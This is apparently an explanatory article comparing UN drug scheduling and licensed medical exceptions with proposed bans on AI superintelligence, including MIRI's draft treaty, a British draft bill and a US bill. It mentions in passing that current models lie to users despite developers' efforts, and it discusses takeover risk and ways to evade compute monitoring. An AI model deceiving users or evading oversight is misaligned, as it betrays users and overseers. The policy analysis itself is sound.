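# Drug scheduling and licensed medical use as a model for permitted AI development under a ban

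## What is being compared, and why drugs?

Drug scheduling is the practice of sorting drugs into official lists, or schedules, each with a common set of controls. At the international level it rests on the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961, amended 1972). People often call the treaty a drug ban, and for most purposes it is one. Article 4 requires every party to limit the production, manufacture, trade, use and possession of narcotic drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". Yet the preamble describes the medical use of narcotics as indispensable for pain relief and adds that "adequate provision must be made" to keep them available, so states that join also accept that hospitals must be able to get drugs such as morphine.

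Since 2025 many scientists and public figures have called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If governments adopted such a ban, they would have to decide whether to allow some of the forbidden work, for purposes such as safety research or medicine, under licence or international inspection. Drug control is one of the few fields in which governments have combined a ban with licensed exceptions almost worldwide and for generations. Its successes and failures are evidence of how such exceptions work in practice.

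The drug treaty's limit on use has a firmer legal footing than its aim of keeping drugs available. Every party has a duty to limit drugs to medicine and science. Availability appears in the preamble, which sets out aims, and in Articles 9 and 12 as part of the work of an expert board, which "shall endeavour" to secure it in co-operation with governments. Supply is therefore one of the purposes of the system states have joined, but it is slightly too strong to claim that the treaty obliges each state to supply morphine.

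### Three treaties and three bodies

The 1961 treaty is called the "Single" Convention because it consolidated earlier agreements. In his introductory note for the United Nations, *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, the law professor Boister explains that six agreements between 1912 and 1936, and three more between 1946 and 1953, had each covered part of the field, and not every state had joined every one. Much of the present control system is older than the 1961 treaty. Agreements from the League of Nations period already required licences for firms along the supply chain, certificates of need from importing countries, and yearly estimates of how much of each drug a country would use.

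Two later treaties widened the system. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances applies graduated controls to drugs such as the sedatives diazepam and phenobarbital. The 1988 convention against illicit traffic added precursors, the chemicals used to make controlled drugs. The International Narcotics Control Board's *International Drug Control Conventions* records 186 parties to the 1961 treaty, 184 to the 1971 treaty and 191 to the 1988 treaty. At the end of January 2023, the treaties listed 141 narcotic drugs, 167 psychotropic substances and 33 precursors.

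Three bodies share the work. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND), a body of states that the UN's Economic and Social Council created in 1946, votes on changes to the schedules. A World Health Organization expert committee assesses a drug's medical value and how liable it is to abuse, then makes a recommendation to the CND. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) monitors the quantities of drugs. The Economic and Social Council elects its thirteen members for five-year terms, and they may not take any post that would impair their impartiality. Every government sends the INCB a yearly estimate of its drug needs, which the INCB examines, confirms and compares with later returns.

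These international bodies supervise governments, and governments police everyone else, including factories, pharmacists and smugglers. Boister describes this as the principle of indirect control. States defended the principle while negotiating the treaty. They rejected an early draft's proposal to let an international body revise a country's estimates without its consent, which they saw as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

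### What a ban on superintelligence asks for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a thirty-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The early signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The institute later put the number of signatures at 134,015. Some legislators have since gone further. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a member of the British parliament introduced a prohibition bill on 8 September 2026.

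Drug law lets doctors use morphine while other uses remain prohibited. The two conditions in the October statement are instead for ending the prohibition on superintelligence, and the statement has no provision for anyone to work on it in the meantime. Scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is controllable unless some of them study systems close to it, which a strict ban could forbid. A licensed exception could allow that research. Scientists could also study weaker systems that the ban permits, but nobody knows how far the results would apply to superintelligence.

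Morphine is allowed in medicine because it relieves pain, a benefit no one disputes. The signatories of the call to prohibit superintelligence mostly deny that it has an equivalent use. According to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), they want controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health and energy, and several add that superintelligence is unnecessary for this. If they are right, the ban would not block these benefits, and research would be the only reason to license work on superintelligence. A developer who believes that only far more capable systems will cure the hardest diseases would consider superintelligence much more like morphine.

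### Compute, weights and thresholds

Drug inspectors can weigh a powder. Regulating AI in a similar way also requires something to measure, and most proposals use the amount of computing that goes into making a system.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. For the most powerful models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for months (Llerena, 2023, *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*). The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without repeating the training. Stealing weights is therefore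 the closest AI equivalent of stealing from a pharmaceutical warehouse, except that the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the training compute is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true total would be lower because real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. This run would need a licence if the law set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it set the threshold at 10²⁶.

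Bluemke, Shoker and colleagues (2024) observe that governments and companies have already begun to use computing power to govern AI. Part of the attraction is that cloud providers already log chip use and bill customers for it by the hour. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) likens this tracking to measuring carbon emissions at the smokestack.

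Compute, however, is only a proxy for the danger. A gram of morphine is itself dangerous, whereas arithmetic operations are harmless and are used for weather forecasts as well as frontier models, so compute corresponds to what drug control calls a precursor.

### Total ban, licensed exception, approval

"Ban" and "licence" cover several legal arrangements, and much confusion about AI proposals comes from running them together.

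A total ban forbids an activity for every purpose. The drafters of the Single Convention considered one for the drugs they thought most dangerous. Their second draft included a duty to prohibit drugs such as heroin completely, and the third would have let an international organ forbid particular narcotics even to doctors. Boister records that absolute prohibition was dropped because the view prevailed that these drugs, too, had medical and scientific uses. The most restrictive list, Schedule IV, still allows small amounts for research, though a state should prohibit a drug on it outright if it judges that its own conditions call for this. Even weapons treaties are seldom total bans. The notes to Article III of the draft AI treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe the Chemical Weapons Convention as a prohibition with some narrow exemptions.

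A ban with licensed exceptions prohibits an activity for everyone except named licence holders, who may do it for stated purposes. A licensed morphine manufacturer may make the drug for medicine, within a limit, and must account for it. Anyone else who makes it commits an offence. A current AI proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence could be fatal to humanity, has a similar structure. The *Summary* of MIRI's draft agreement combines a prohibited level of training with the power to authorise certain specialised runs, for instance for narrow safety or medical purposes.

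Under an approval system, a company may develop a new medicine if it follows the rules on trials, but it may not sell the product until a regulator has reviewed the test results and agreed. After that, the company can ordinarily sell as much as doctors prescribe. Several proposals for AI follow this model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, for example, Belfield (2024) suggests risk assessments and pre-approvals tied to the amount of compute. The United States may have drifted into a similar system without legislation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the frontier model framework the administration reportedly finalised in August 2026 is voluntary in name only.

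Morphine shows the difference between approval and licensed exception because it is subject to both. A regulator must find it safe and effective enough to sell as a medicine. Because it is also a narcotic, each commercial step requires a licence, and the national total must stay within the estimate however good the clinical evidence is. Under an approval system for AI, a regulator would assess whether a given model is safe. A licensed exception would also restrict who may build it, for what purpose, and how much such development is allowed in total.

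The October statement is hard to place in any one of the three. It is worded as a ban with conditions for ending it. But Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On his reading it is close to approval, because a developer who could prove safety would be allowed to go ahead, subject to public consent.

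### Where others have looked for a model

Writers on the international control of AI have mostly turned to precedents other than drug scheduling. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys how scholars use the nuclear precedent and lists the others: civil aviation, the UN climate panel, the particle-physics laboratory CERN, health partnerships, financial standard-setters and various arms control agreements. The chapters on institutional analogies in a collection from Microsoft cover much the same bodies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and the speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* adds the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases. The approval of new medicines has its own literature.

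A full proposal built on the Single Convention is hard to find. There may be none, but there is little evidence for that. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, and in a field with so many, a search could easily miss one based on drug control.

There is a good reason to prefer nuclear models. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* points out that AI has a narrow supply chain, in which one company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips and one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Opium needs only a field, so in this respect AI looks easier to control than drugs. But nuclear treaties deal mainly with states and a limited number of plants, whereas drug control has to reach commercial firms, hospitals and millions of individual users, and AI already has all of these. Drug regulators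 also have long experience with controlling quantities, which tend to get little attention in the nuclear and chemical comparisons.

### Four questions for a licensed exception

Any exception to a ban on superintelligence would have to settle four matters that the drug treaties settle in their own way.

The Single Convention names the substances it controls, so a chemist can test a seized powder and determine whether it is listed. There is no such test for superintelligence, and definitions of it differ. Hardin's press release refers to AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the October statement, as Castanet quotes it, refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* requires only performance above human level "in most or all domains". A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another.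 Regulators could list activities instead, and Lawfare identifies three stages at which a licence might apply: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it.

Each government's estimate caps how much it may make and import in a year. A government can amend its estimate at any time if its medical needs change, so the INCB insists that estimates are not quotas. An AI regime would have to choose a unit, such as total training compute or the number of permitted runs, and then define what counts as need.

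Diversion is the passage of a legally made or legally held drug into illegal hands. To prevent it in international trade, the importing and exporting countries must each authorise a shipment, and officials later compare the papers to check that what left is what arrived. This accounting works because a stolen kilogram leaves a shortfall. It would not detect the copying of an AI model's weights, because the original stays in place.

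For drugs, the CND can widen the exception by changing the schedules, and each government can ask for a larger estimate. The October statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached consensus. Whoever held that power would come under pressure from those with something to sell. Boister recounts that in the negotiations before 1961, the industrial states that made synthetic drugs opposed restrictions on manufactured medicines, while the opium-growing states fought for looser rules on opium and tighter ones on synthetics. Governments whose companies build frontier AI would probably bargain in the same way.

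## What exceptions do current proposals for a superintelligence ban allow?

Unlike the October 2025 statement, several proposals set out, in varying detail, what people could still do during a ban. A draft treaty from MIRI would let inspectors approve some training runs and exempt others from its limits. A bill in the US Congress would permanently ban superintelligence and require federal approval for a wider class of advanced AI. A British draft would make any work towards superintelligence a crime and expressly rule out research as a defence.

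### Three bands of training in the MIRI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Its rules for AI training depend on the amount of computation used. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval before starting, and inspectors monitor the run. Below 10²² FLOP, developers can train a model without telling anyone.

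The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limited training compute instead, and set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, partly to allow for improvements in algorithms.

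The limits also make it unnecessary to prove that a system is a superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. Under the same article, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so an inspector only has to count the operations used in training.

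The treaty would let companies keep running existing models on monitored chips, but it would limit further training of any model that predates the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. The weights of many such models are already public. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications. The exception for existing models would matter most to most users, because the chatbots they already use would keep working.

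A developer could try to train in secret, so the treaty also controls hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen running at full capacity need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. An illegal run on undeclared chips would therefore be very slow.

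The hardware limit is much less effective for the middle band. In a year, the same sixteen chips could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations without inspection, fifty times the reporting threshold. Governments would have to learn of such runs in some other way, such as from whistleblowers, whom the treaty protects.

All of these permissions, including owning large clusters of AI chips and doing the supervised work, apply only to countries that join the treaty. Members may not sell chips to non-members. A country that leaves must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the treaty allows other members to respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

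### Approvals, carve-outs and restricted research

In the middle band, a developer needs approval for each training run. Its government reports the plan to an international Coalition Technical Body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff can examine the material on site and may refuse the run if they do not get enough access. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then be present and approve the run in writing, wherever it takes place. Either side can refuse or ask for changes. The developer may use only methods on an official whitelist and must provide saved copies of the model on request. If monitoring shows worrying behaviour, the Technical Body can order a pause.

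Article IV also lets the Technical Body make carve-outs for specific activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General deems safe. These are the closest thing in the treaty to a licensed exception. For these activities, the Technical Body can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under its own oversight, or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval. The United States and China can each veto a carve-out.

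This power is broad because Article IV has permitted purposes, as the drug treaty does, but lacks the estimates that the treaty uses to cap quantities. A Director-General who considered medical AI safe could approve one very large medical run or fifty, without having to show that medicine needed any of them. The remaining safeguards are the two vetoes and the whitelist, which still applies to runs under a carve-out.

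Better methods can achieve the same result with less computing, so the treaty restricts research as well. Article VIII covers:

- more powerful or efficient ways of training general-purpose systems
- techniques for training outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient chips

A research division of the Technical Body sorts these topics into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. The two lists work much like drug schedules, and the division can propose moving a topic from one to the other. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

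The status of research on making superintelligence safe is less clear. Scientists could study existing models, train small ones freely and apply to do larger training runs. But some safety research looks for better ways to train models, and it might count as restricted because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. A researcher could ask the division for a ruling, which would settle the easy cases but probably lead to disputes over the others.

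### Who could relax the treaty

An Executive Council controls the thresholds, the whitelist and the boundaries of research. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other countries may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on the result unless the council admits them as members.

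In drug control, by contrast, a body of states votes on changes to the schedules. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that it reflects which countries lead in AI and can act quickly. But most governments would be accepting limits on their own industries that only two countries could change.

Lifting the ban altogether would be a much larger decision, and Scher and colleagues expect it could take decades. They suggest that researchers would first need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and that experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty's articles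 on revision and duration include none of these conditions, so the council would not be legally required to apply them.

Scher and colleagues rejected ordinary licensing, one of the alternatives they considered, because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align an advanced AI. An official who licenses a morphine factory knows what morphine does, but even thorough checks on an applicant would not tell an official what a training run close to superintelligence might produce. If this is right, a regulator can sensibly license only work that stays far from superintelligence, which is roughly what the middle band allows.

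### The British draft

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft statute for the United Kingdom, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg so that sympathetic lawmakers could introduce it (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The prohibition bill that reached Parliament on 8 September 2026 may differ from the draft in its details.

The draft defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise or circumvent the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The draft also regulates three kinds of precursor:

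- A precursor resource is a measurable input to development. Ministers must list computing power as one.
- A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is approaching superintelligence. The list must include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
- A precursor accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The one that ministers must list is AI that carries out AI research itself.

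Of these, only the resources resemble the precursor chemicals of drug control, which are ingredients. A skill is a property of the finished system.

The draft relies on records to control computing power. The government would designate the main suppliers and publish a register of them. Each designated supplier would keep its own register of customers, recording how much computing each one receives and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. It would also send the government regular returns showing its total capacity and the share going to each large customer. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its computing power for an offence. These duties resemble the record-keeping in drug control, but without its ceilings. Parts 2 and 3 of the draft, which contain the offences and the precursor controls, set no limit on how much computing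 a customer may use.

Developers would have to take precautions against improving the precursor skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the unwanted behaviour. Before making these rules, ministers would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution was meant to reduce the risk. They would have to review that explanation at least every six months. Most AI development could then continue without a permit.

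Under the British draft, deliberate work towards superintelligence would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. Section 7(3) rules out three defences: that the work was meant to bring benefits, that the developer followed a voluntary safety code, and that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to hack computer systems autonomously so that banks can test their security. The laboratory commits the offence if it sets out to make the model materially better at hacking, because the draft treats deliberately improving a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence. The Single Convention, by contrast, makes an exception for medicine and science.

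Section 7(3) does not apply to the separate offence of acting recklessly. In those cases a court would ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have taken the risk, so a defendant could try to argue that the benefits justified it. The court would also have to consider any extra precautions the developer took, but not those designed to manage the dangers of a superintelligence after its creation, such as a secure site to contain it. Combining this law with supervised facilities would require amending it.

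The draft bans automated AI research only where an AI system shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved those goals or methods before each important stage. Researchers who gave these approvals could therefore still use AI heavily. The draft's definition of the precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the draft has no such wording for these approvals, so courts would have to decide whether a quick signature was enough.

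Parts 2 and 3 contain no provision for licences. They also bind the Crown, so government laboratories would have no exemption. Parliament could add a licence later without contradicting section 7(3), which excludes only safety arrangements that no statute requires. It would still have to write a defence for licence holders. The aims in the draft's purpose clause are to "achieve and maintain" prevention and to secure progress towards an international agreement. The clause gives no condition for ending the ban.

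### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's upper limit. The pause would therefore not cover a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI's proposed treaty would prohibit.

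The sponsors' documents differ on what counts as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. Their press release on the day of introduction, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The difference matters for AI of about human ability, which Scher and colleagues expect to arrive before superintelligence. The summary's wording would ban such AI permanently, but a company might get approval for it under the press release's wording, which agrees with Stan's account of the bill's text.

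Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter is a licence for the company, and the other two steps resemble the approval of a new medicine. The sponsors' summaries mention no cap on how much advanced AI the chartered companies could build in total.

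The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, even if nobody had shown that advanced AI was safe. A president who favoured rapid development could shorten the pause by appointing officials to write weak rules quickly, while a president who ignored the law and left the department unstaffed would prolong it. Sanders's bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would instead keep its moratorium in place until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI.

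The September bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion could be hard for developers to avoid, since Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If regulators applied the ban strictly, it might cover products already on sale. But the bill may be milder in practice. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and according to the press release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might therefore be able to repair a system and keep it.

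The bill allows no such repair for superintelligence itself, and the department would supervise its destruction. The sponsors' summaries list no exception for research. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. Like most signatories of the October statement, he expects those benefits to come from systems that remain legal.

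### One authorised laboratory, or tiers by ability

Another approach limits the exception to a single institution. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a laboratory jointly supported by member states, with a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. Narrow AI systems would stay legal. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti also co-wrote, includes an international laboratory as part of a wider system of controls.

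A single laboratory would be easier to inspect than many and would have no authorised competitor to race against, but it would concentrate the most capable AI in one place, and every member would have to trust the people in charge. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to their own plan, and they object that an international body would not know how to align superintelligence either. Yet they also suggest a globally monitored development project as one of the conditions for lifting the ban. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, since MAGIC would work during the moratorium, while the project Scher and colleagues suggest would have to wait until alignment research had matured.

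Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sorts AI systems by their abilities as well as by computing power. Its controls depend on how far a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, and are strictest for systems strong in all three. It also forbids development above a cap on computing power until countries agree to lift the cap. This scheme could treat a specialised scientific model more leniently than a general-purpose agent of the same size, whereas MIRI's treaty treats them alike unless someone grants a carve-out. But to control a system's training, officials would have to judge its abilities before it existed, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this with confidence.

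### The case against a ban

President Trump opposes international controls of this kind. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes him telling the United Nations that the United States rejects "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". Roll Call reports that in the same week he described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Wider exceptions would not answer this objection. The Single Convention lets governments have the morphine they want for their hospitals, but a government that wants superintelligence for strategic advantage gains little from permission to train medical software or self-driving cars.

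Opponents also argue that if the United States slows down while China continues, it will lose its lead. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Treaty advocates partly agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

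The argument about China is a serious problem for the Sanders-Casar bill if the bill stands alone. In response, its sponsors would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against development elsewhere. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The argument is weaker against MIRI's treaty, which would bind China too, but it would apply again if either side suspected the other of cheating.

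Some people who take the risks seriously still think a ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but told Roll Call that his organisation favoured "a more measured approach". One alternative is a short pause in which AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak for this work, and that systems capable of it may be too dangerous to rely on. They accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead.

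They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument assumes that somebody manages to build an obedient superintelligence, which they think developers are not on track to do. Their other fear, that humans would lose control of the system altogether, is a stronger reason to accept intrusive controls.

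The American bill has support from some employees of the companies it would restrict, including a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members have struggled to agree even on milder rules.

### The proposals by tier

| Proposal | Forbidden | Allowed with permission or supervision | Free of prior approval | What would relax or end the ban |
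|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; prohibited research | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, with US and Chinese approval; carve-outs from the Technical Body, even above 10²⁴ FLOP; controlled research | Training below 10²² FLOP; research on specific applications | Consensus of the Executive Council; suggested tests include a long record of success in alignment |
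| British draft by ControlAI | Deliberate or reckless work towards superintelligence; AI research by AI systems without human approval at each stage | No licence in Parts 2 and 3 | Other AI development, with precautions against precursor skills | No condition in the purpose clause |
| US bill by Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence; systems with precursor characteristics | After the pause, systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, with a charter and approval from the new department | Smaller systems without precursor characteristics | The pause ends when the department has staff and rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
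| MAGIC | Advanced AI outside the joint laboratory | Advanced AI inside the laboratory, under its member states | Narrow AI | The laboratory can work while the moratorium lasts |
| Aguirre's tiers | Systems above the computing cap | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, below the cap | Systems weak in all three | International agreement to lift the cap |

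## How is a drug placed on a schedule, and what does each schedule permit?

Most of the AI proposals above sort systems by how much computing went into them. Drug control has no single measure like this, so officials judge substances one at a time. The schedule they choose determines whether patients need a prescription, whether each foreign shipment needs a permit, and whether a government must consider confining the drug to research.

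### The four schedules

Schedule I, the Single Convention's standard list, includes morphine, cocaine, fentanyl, opium and cannabis. Companies need a licence to make or trade in these drugs, every import and export needs its own authorisation, and patients need a prescription. *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes Schedule I drugs as highly addictive and highly liable to abuse, or convertible into drugs that are.

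Codeine, a weaker painkiller than morphine, is in Schedule II. Its manufacturers and wholesalers face the same controls as morphine's, but the treaty does not oblige states to require prescriptions or to make pharmacists record each sale, though national law can be stricter.

Schedule III lists preparations, which are finished medicines. It covers tablets that combine codeine with another ingredient and contain no more than 100 milligrams of codeine each, according to the United Nations' *Schedules of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961* (2024). The treaty therefore requires a company to get an import authorisation for pure codeine, but not for tablets of codeine and paracetamol. Even morphine and cocaine can qualify for Schedule III in very weak mixtures, provided nobody can readily recover a dangerous amount of the drug.

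Heroin and the seventeen other drugs in Schedule IV are also in Schedule I, because Schedule IV only adds controls to those of Schedule I. The order from mildest to strictest is therefore III, II, I, IV.

A drug can go in Schedule IV only if the World Health Organization (WHO) finds that it is particularly liable to abuse and harm, and that no substantial medical advantage offsets this. Under Article 3 of the United Nations treaty, an advantage counts only if drugs outside Schedule IV lack it. Heroin relieves severe pain, for example, but so does morphine, which is not in Schedule IV. Under a similar test for AI, regulators would check whether a weaker system could do the same job before permitting anyone to build a stronger one.

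### Research under government supervision

Article 2(5) of the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs 1961* gives states two extra duties for Schedule IV drugs. A state must adopt any special controls it thinks a drug's dangers require. It must also prohibit production, trade, possession and use if it thinks conditions in the country make this the best way to protect public health and welfare. Even then, it can allow the amounts needed for "medical and scientific research only", including clinical trials under its "direct supervision and control".

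Each state judges for itself whether it must prohibit a drug. One country can let doctors prescribe heroin while another bans it outside research, and both comply with the treaty. On the most natural reading, the requirement of direct supervision applies to clinical trials, in which people take the drug, but not to laboratory work, which falls under the ordinary licensing rules.

The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances is stricter about research. Its four schedules run in order from strictest to mildest. Schedule I contains drugs such as LSD, which governments considered especially dangerous and of little or no medical value. Article 7 requires parties to prohibit all use of these drugs except for scientific and very limited medical purposes. Only authorised people may use them, and only in medical or scientific establishments that the government directly controls or has specifically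 approved.

Making, trading or possessing a Schedule I drug also needs a special licence or prior authorisation. UNODC adds that a shipment may cross a border only between government authorities or people whom both governments have specifically authorised. States must limit what each user receives to the quantity needed for the authorised purpose. Under a stricter earlier draft, a research authorisation would have covered only one delivery unless all the deliveries belonged to one approved project.

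These two clauses are the closest equivalents in drug law to a supervised AI facility. Article 7 is the better model because it applies in every member country and restricts where the work is done as well as who does it. A private university can qualify, so the state does not have to run the laboratory.

Under both clauses, however, only the state where the work takes place supervises it. No foreign inspector has to approve an experiment with LSD, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve every training run in its middle band. National supervision is easier to accept for LSD because a badly run laboratory mostly endangers people nearby. If an AI experiment could endanger everyone, other governments would have good reason to want to send their own inspectors.

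*Regime change* (Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2012) points out that the Single Convention never clearly defines the "medical and scientific purposes" it permits, and that this gap, inherited from a 1925 agreement, leaves states considerable freedom. An AI treaty that allowed "safety research" without defining it would leave even more, because a company could describe much of its ordinary development work as safety research.

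### From notification to appeal

Scheduling begins when a member state or WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General about a substance. The notification includes the chemical formula and supporting evidence, such as clinical data. The Secretary-General forwards the notification to every party and to the UN's drug commission, the CND. If a state sent the notification, the Secretary-General also forwards it to WHO.

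WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence then assesses the substance. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) explains that the committee may begin with a short pre-review to decide whether a full "critical review" is needed. A critical review covers the substance's chemistry, toxicity, medical uses, potential for dependence and illicit trade. For its 2025 reviews, WHO openly invited authors to contribute and posted their reports online for comment, according to CND Blog (2025), which covers UN drug meetings.

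Under the Single Convention, the committee assesses whether people are likely to abuse a substance in a similar way to drugs already in Schedule I or II, and with similar ill effects. In practice, it compares the substance with morphine, cocaine or cannabis. A substance that fails this comparison can still qualify for scheduling if it can be converted into a controlled drug.

The test is imprecise. In 2003 the committee complained that its guidelines did not specify how similar a substance had to be to the drugs it was compared with. Those drugs had also gone unreviewed for decades. According to Hallam and colleagues, WHO last reviewed heroin in 1949, and cannabis and coca leaf in 1965.

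Governments can act before the review ends. Under the Single Convention, the CND can require all parties to provisionally treat a suspected drug as a Schedule I drug. Under the 1971 treaty, each state decides whether to apply provisional controls. Britain started this process for mephedrone, a stimulant, in 2014. Hallam and colleagues urge caution because provisional controls take effect before anyone has thoroughly examined the science and may restrict a substance that turns out not to need control.

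Once WHO has made its recommendation, the 53 members of the CND vote on each proposed change. The two treaties differ in how the vote works and what follows from it:

| | Single Convention | 1971 Convention |
|---|---|---|
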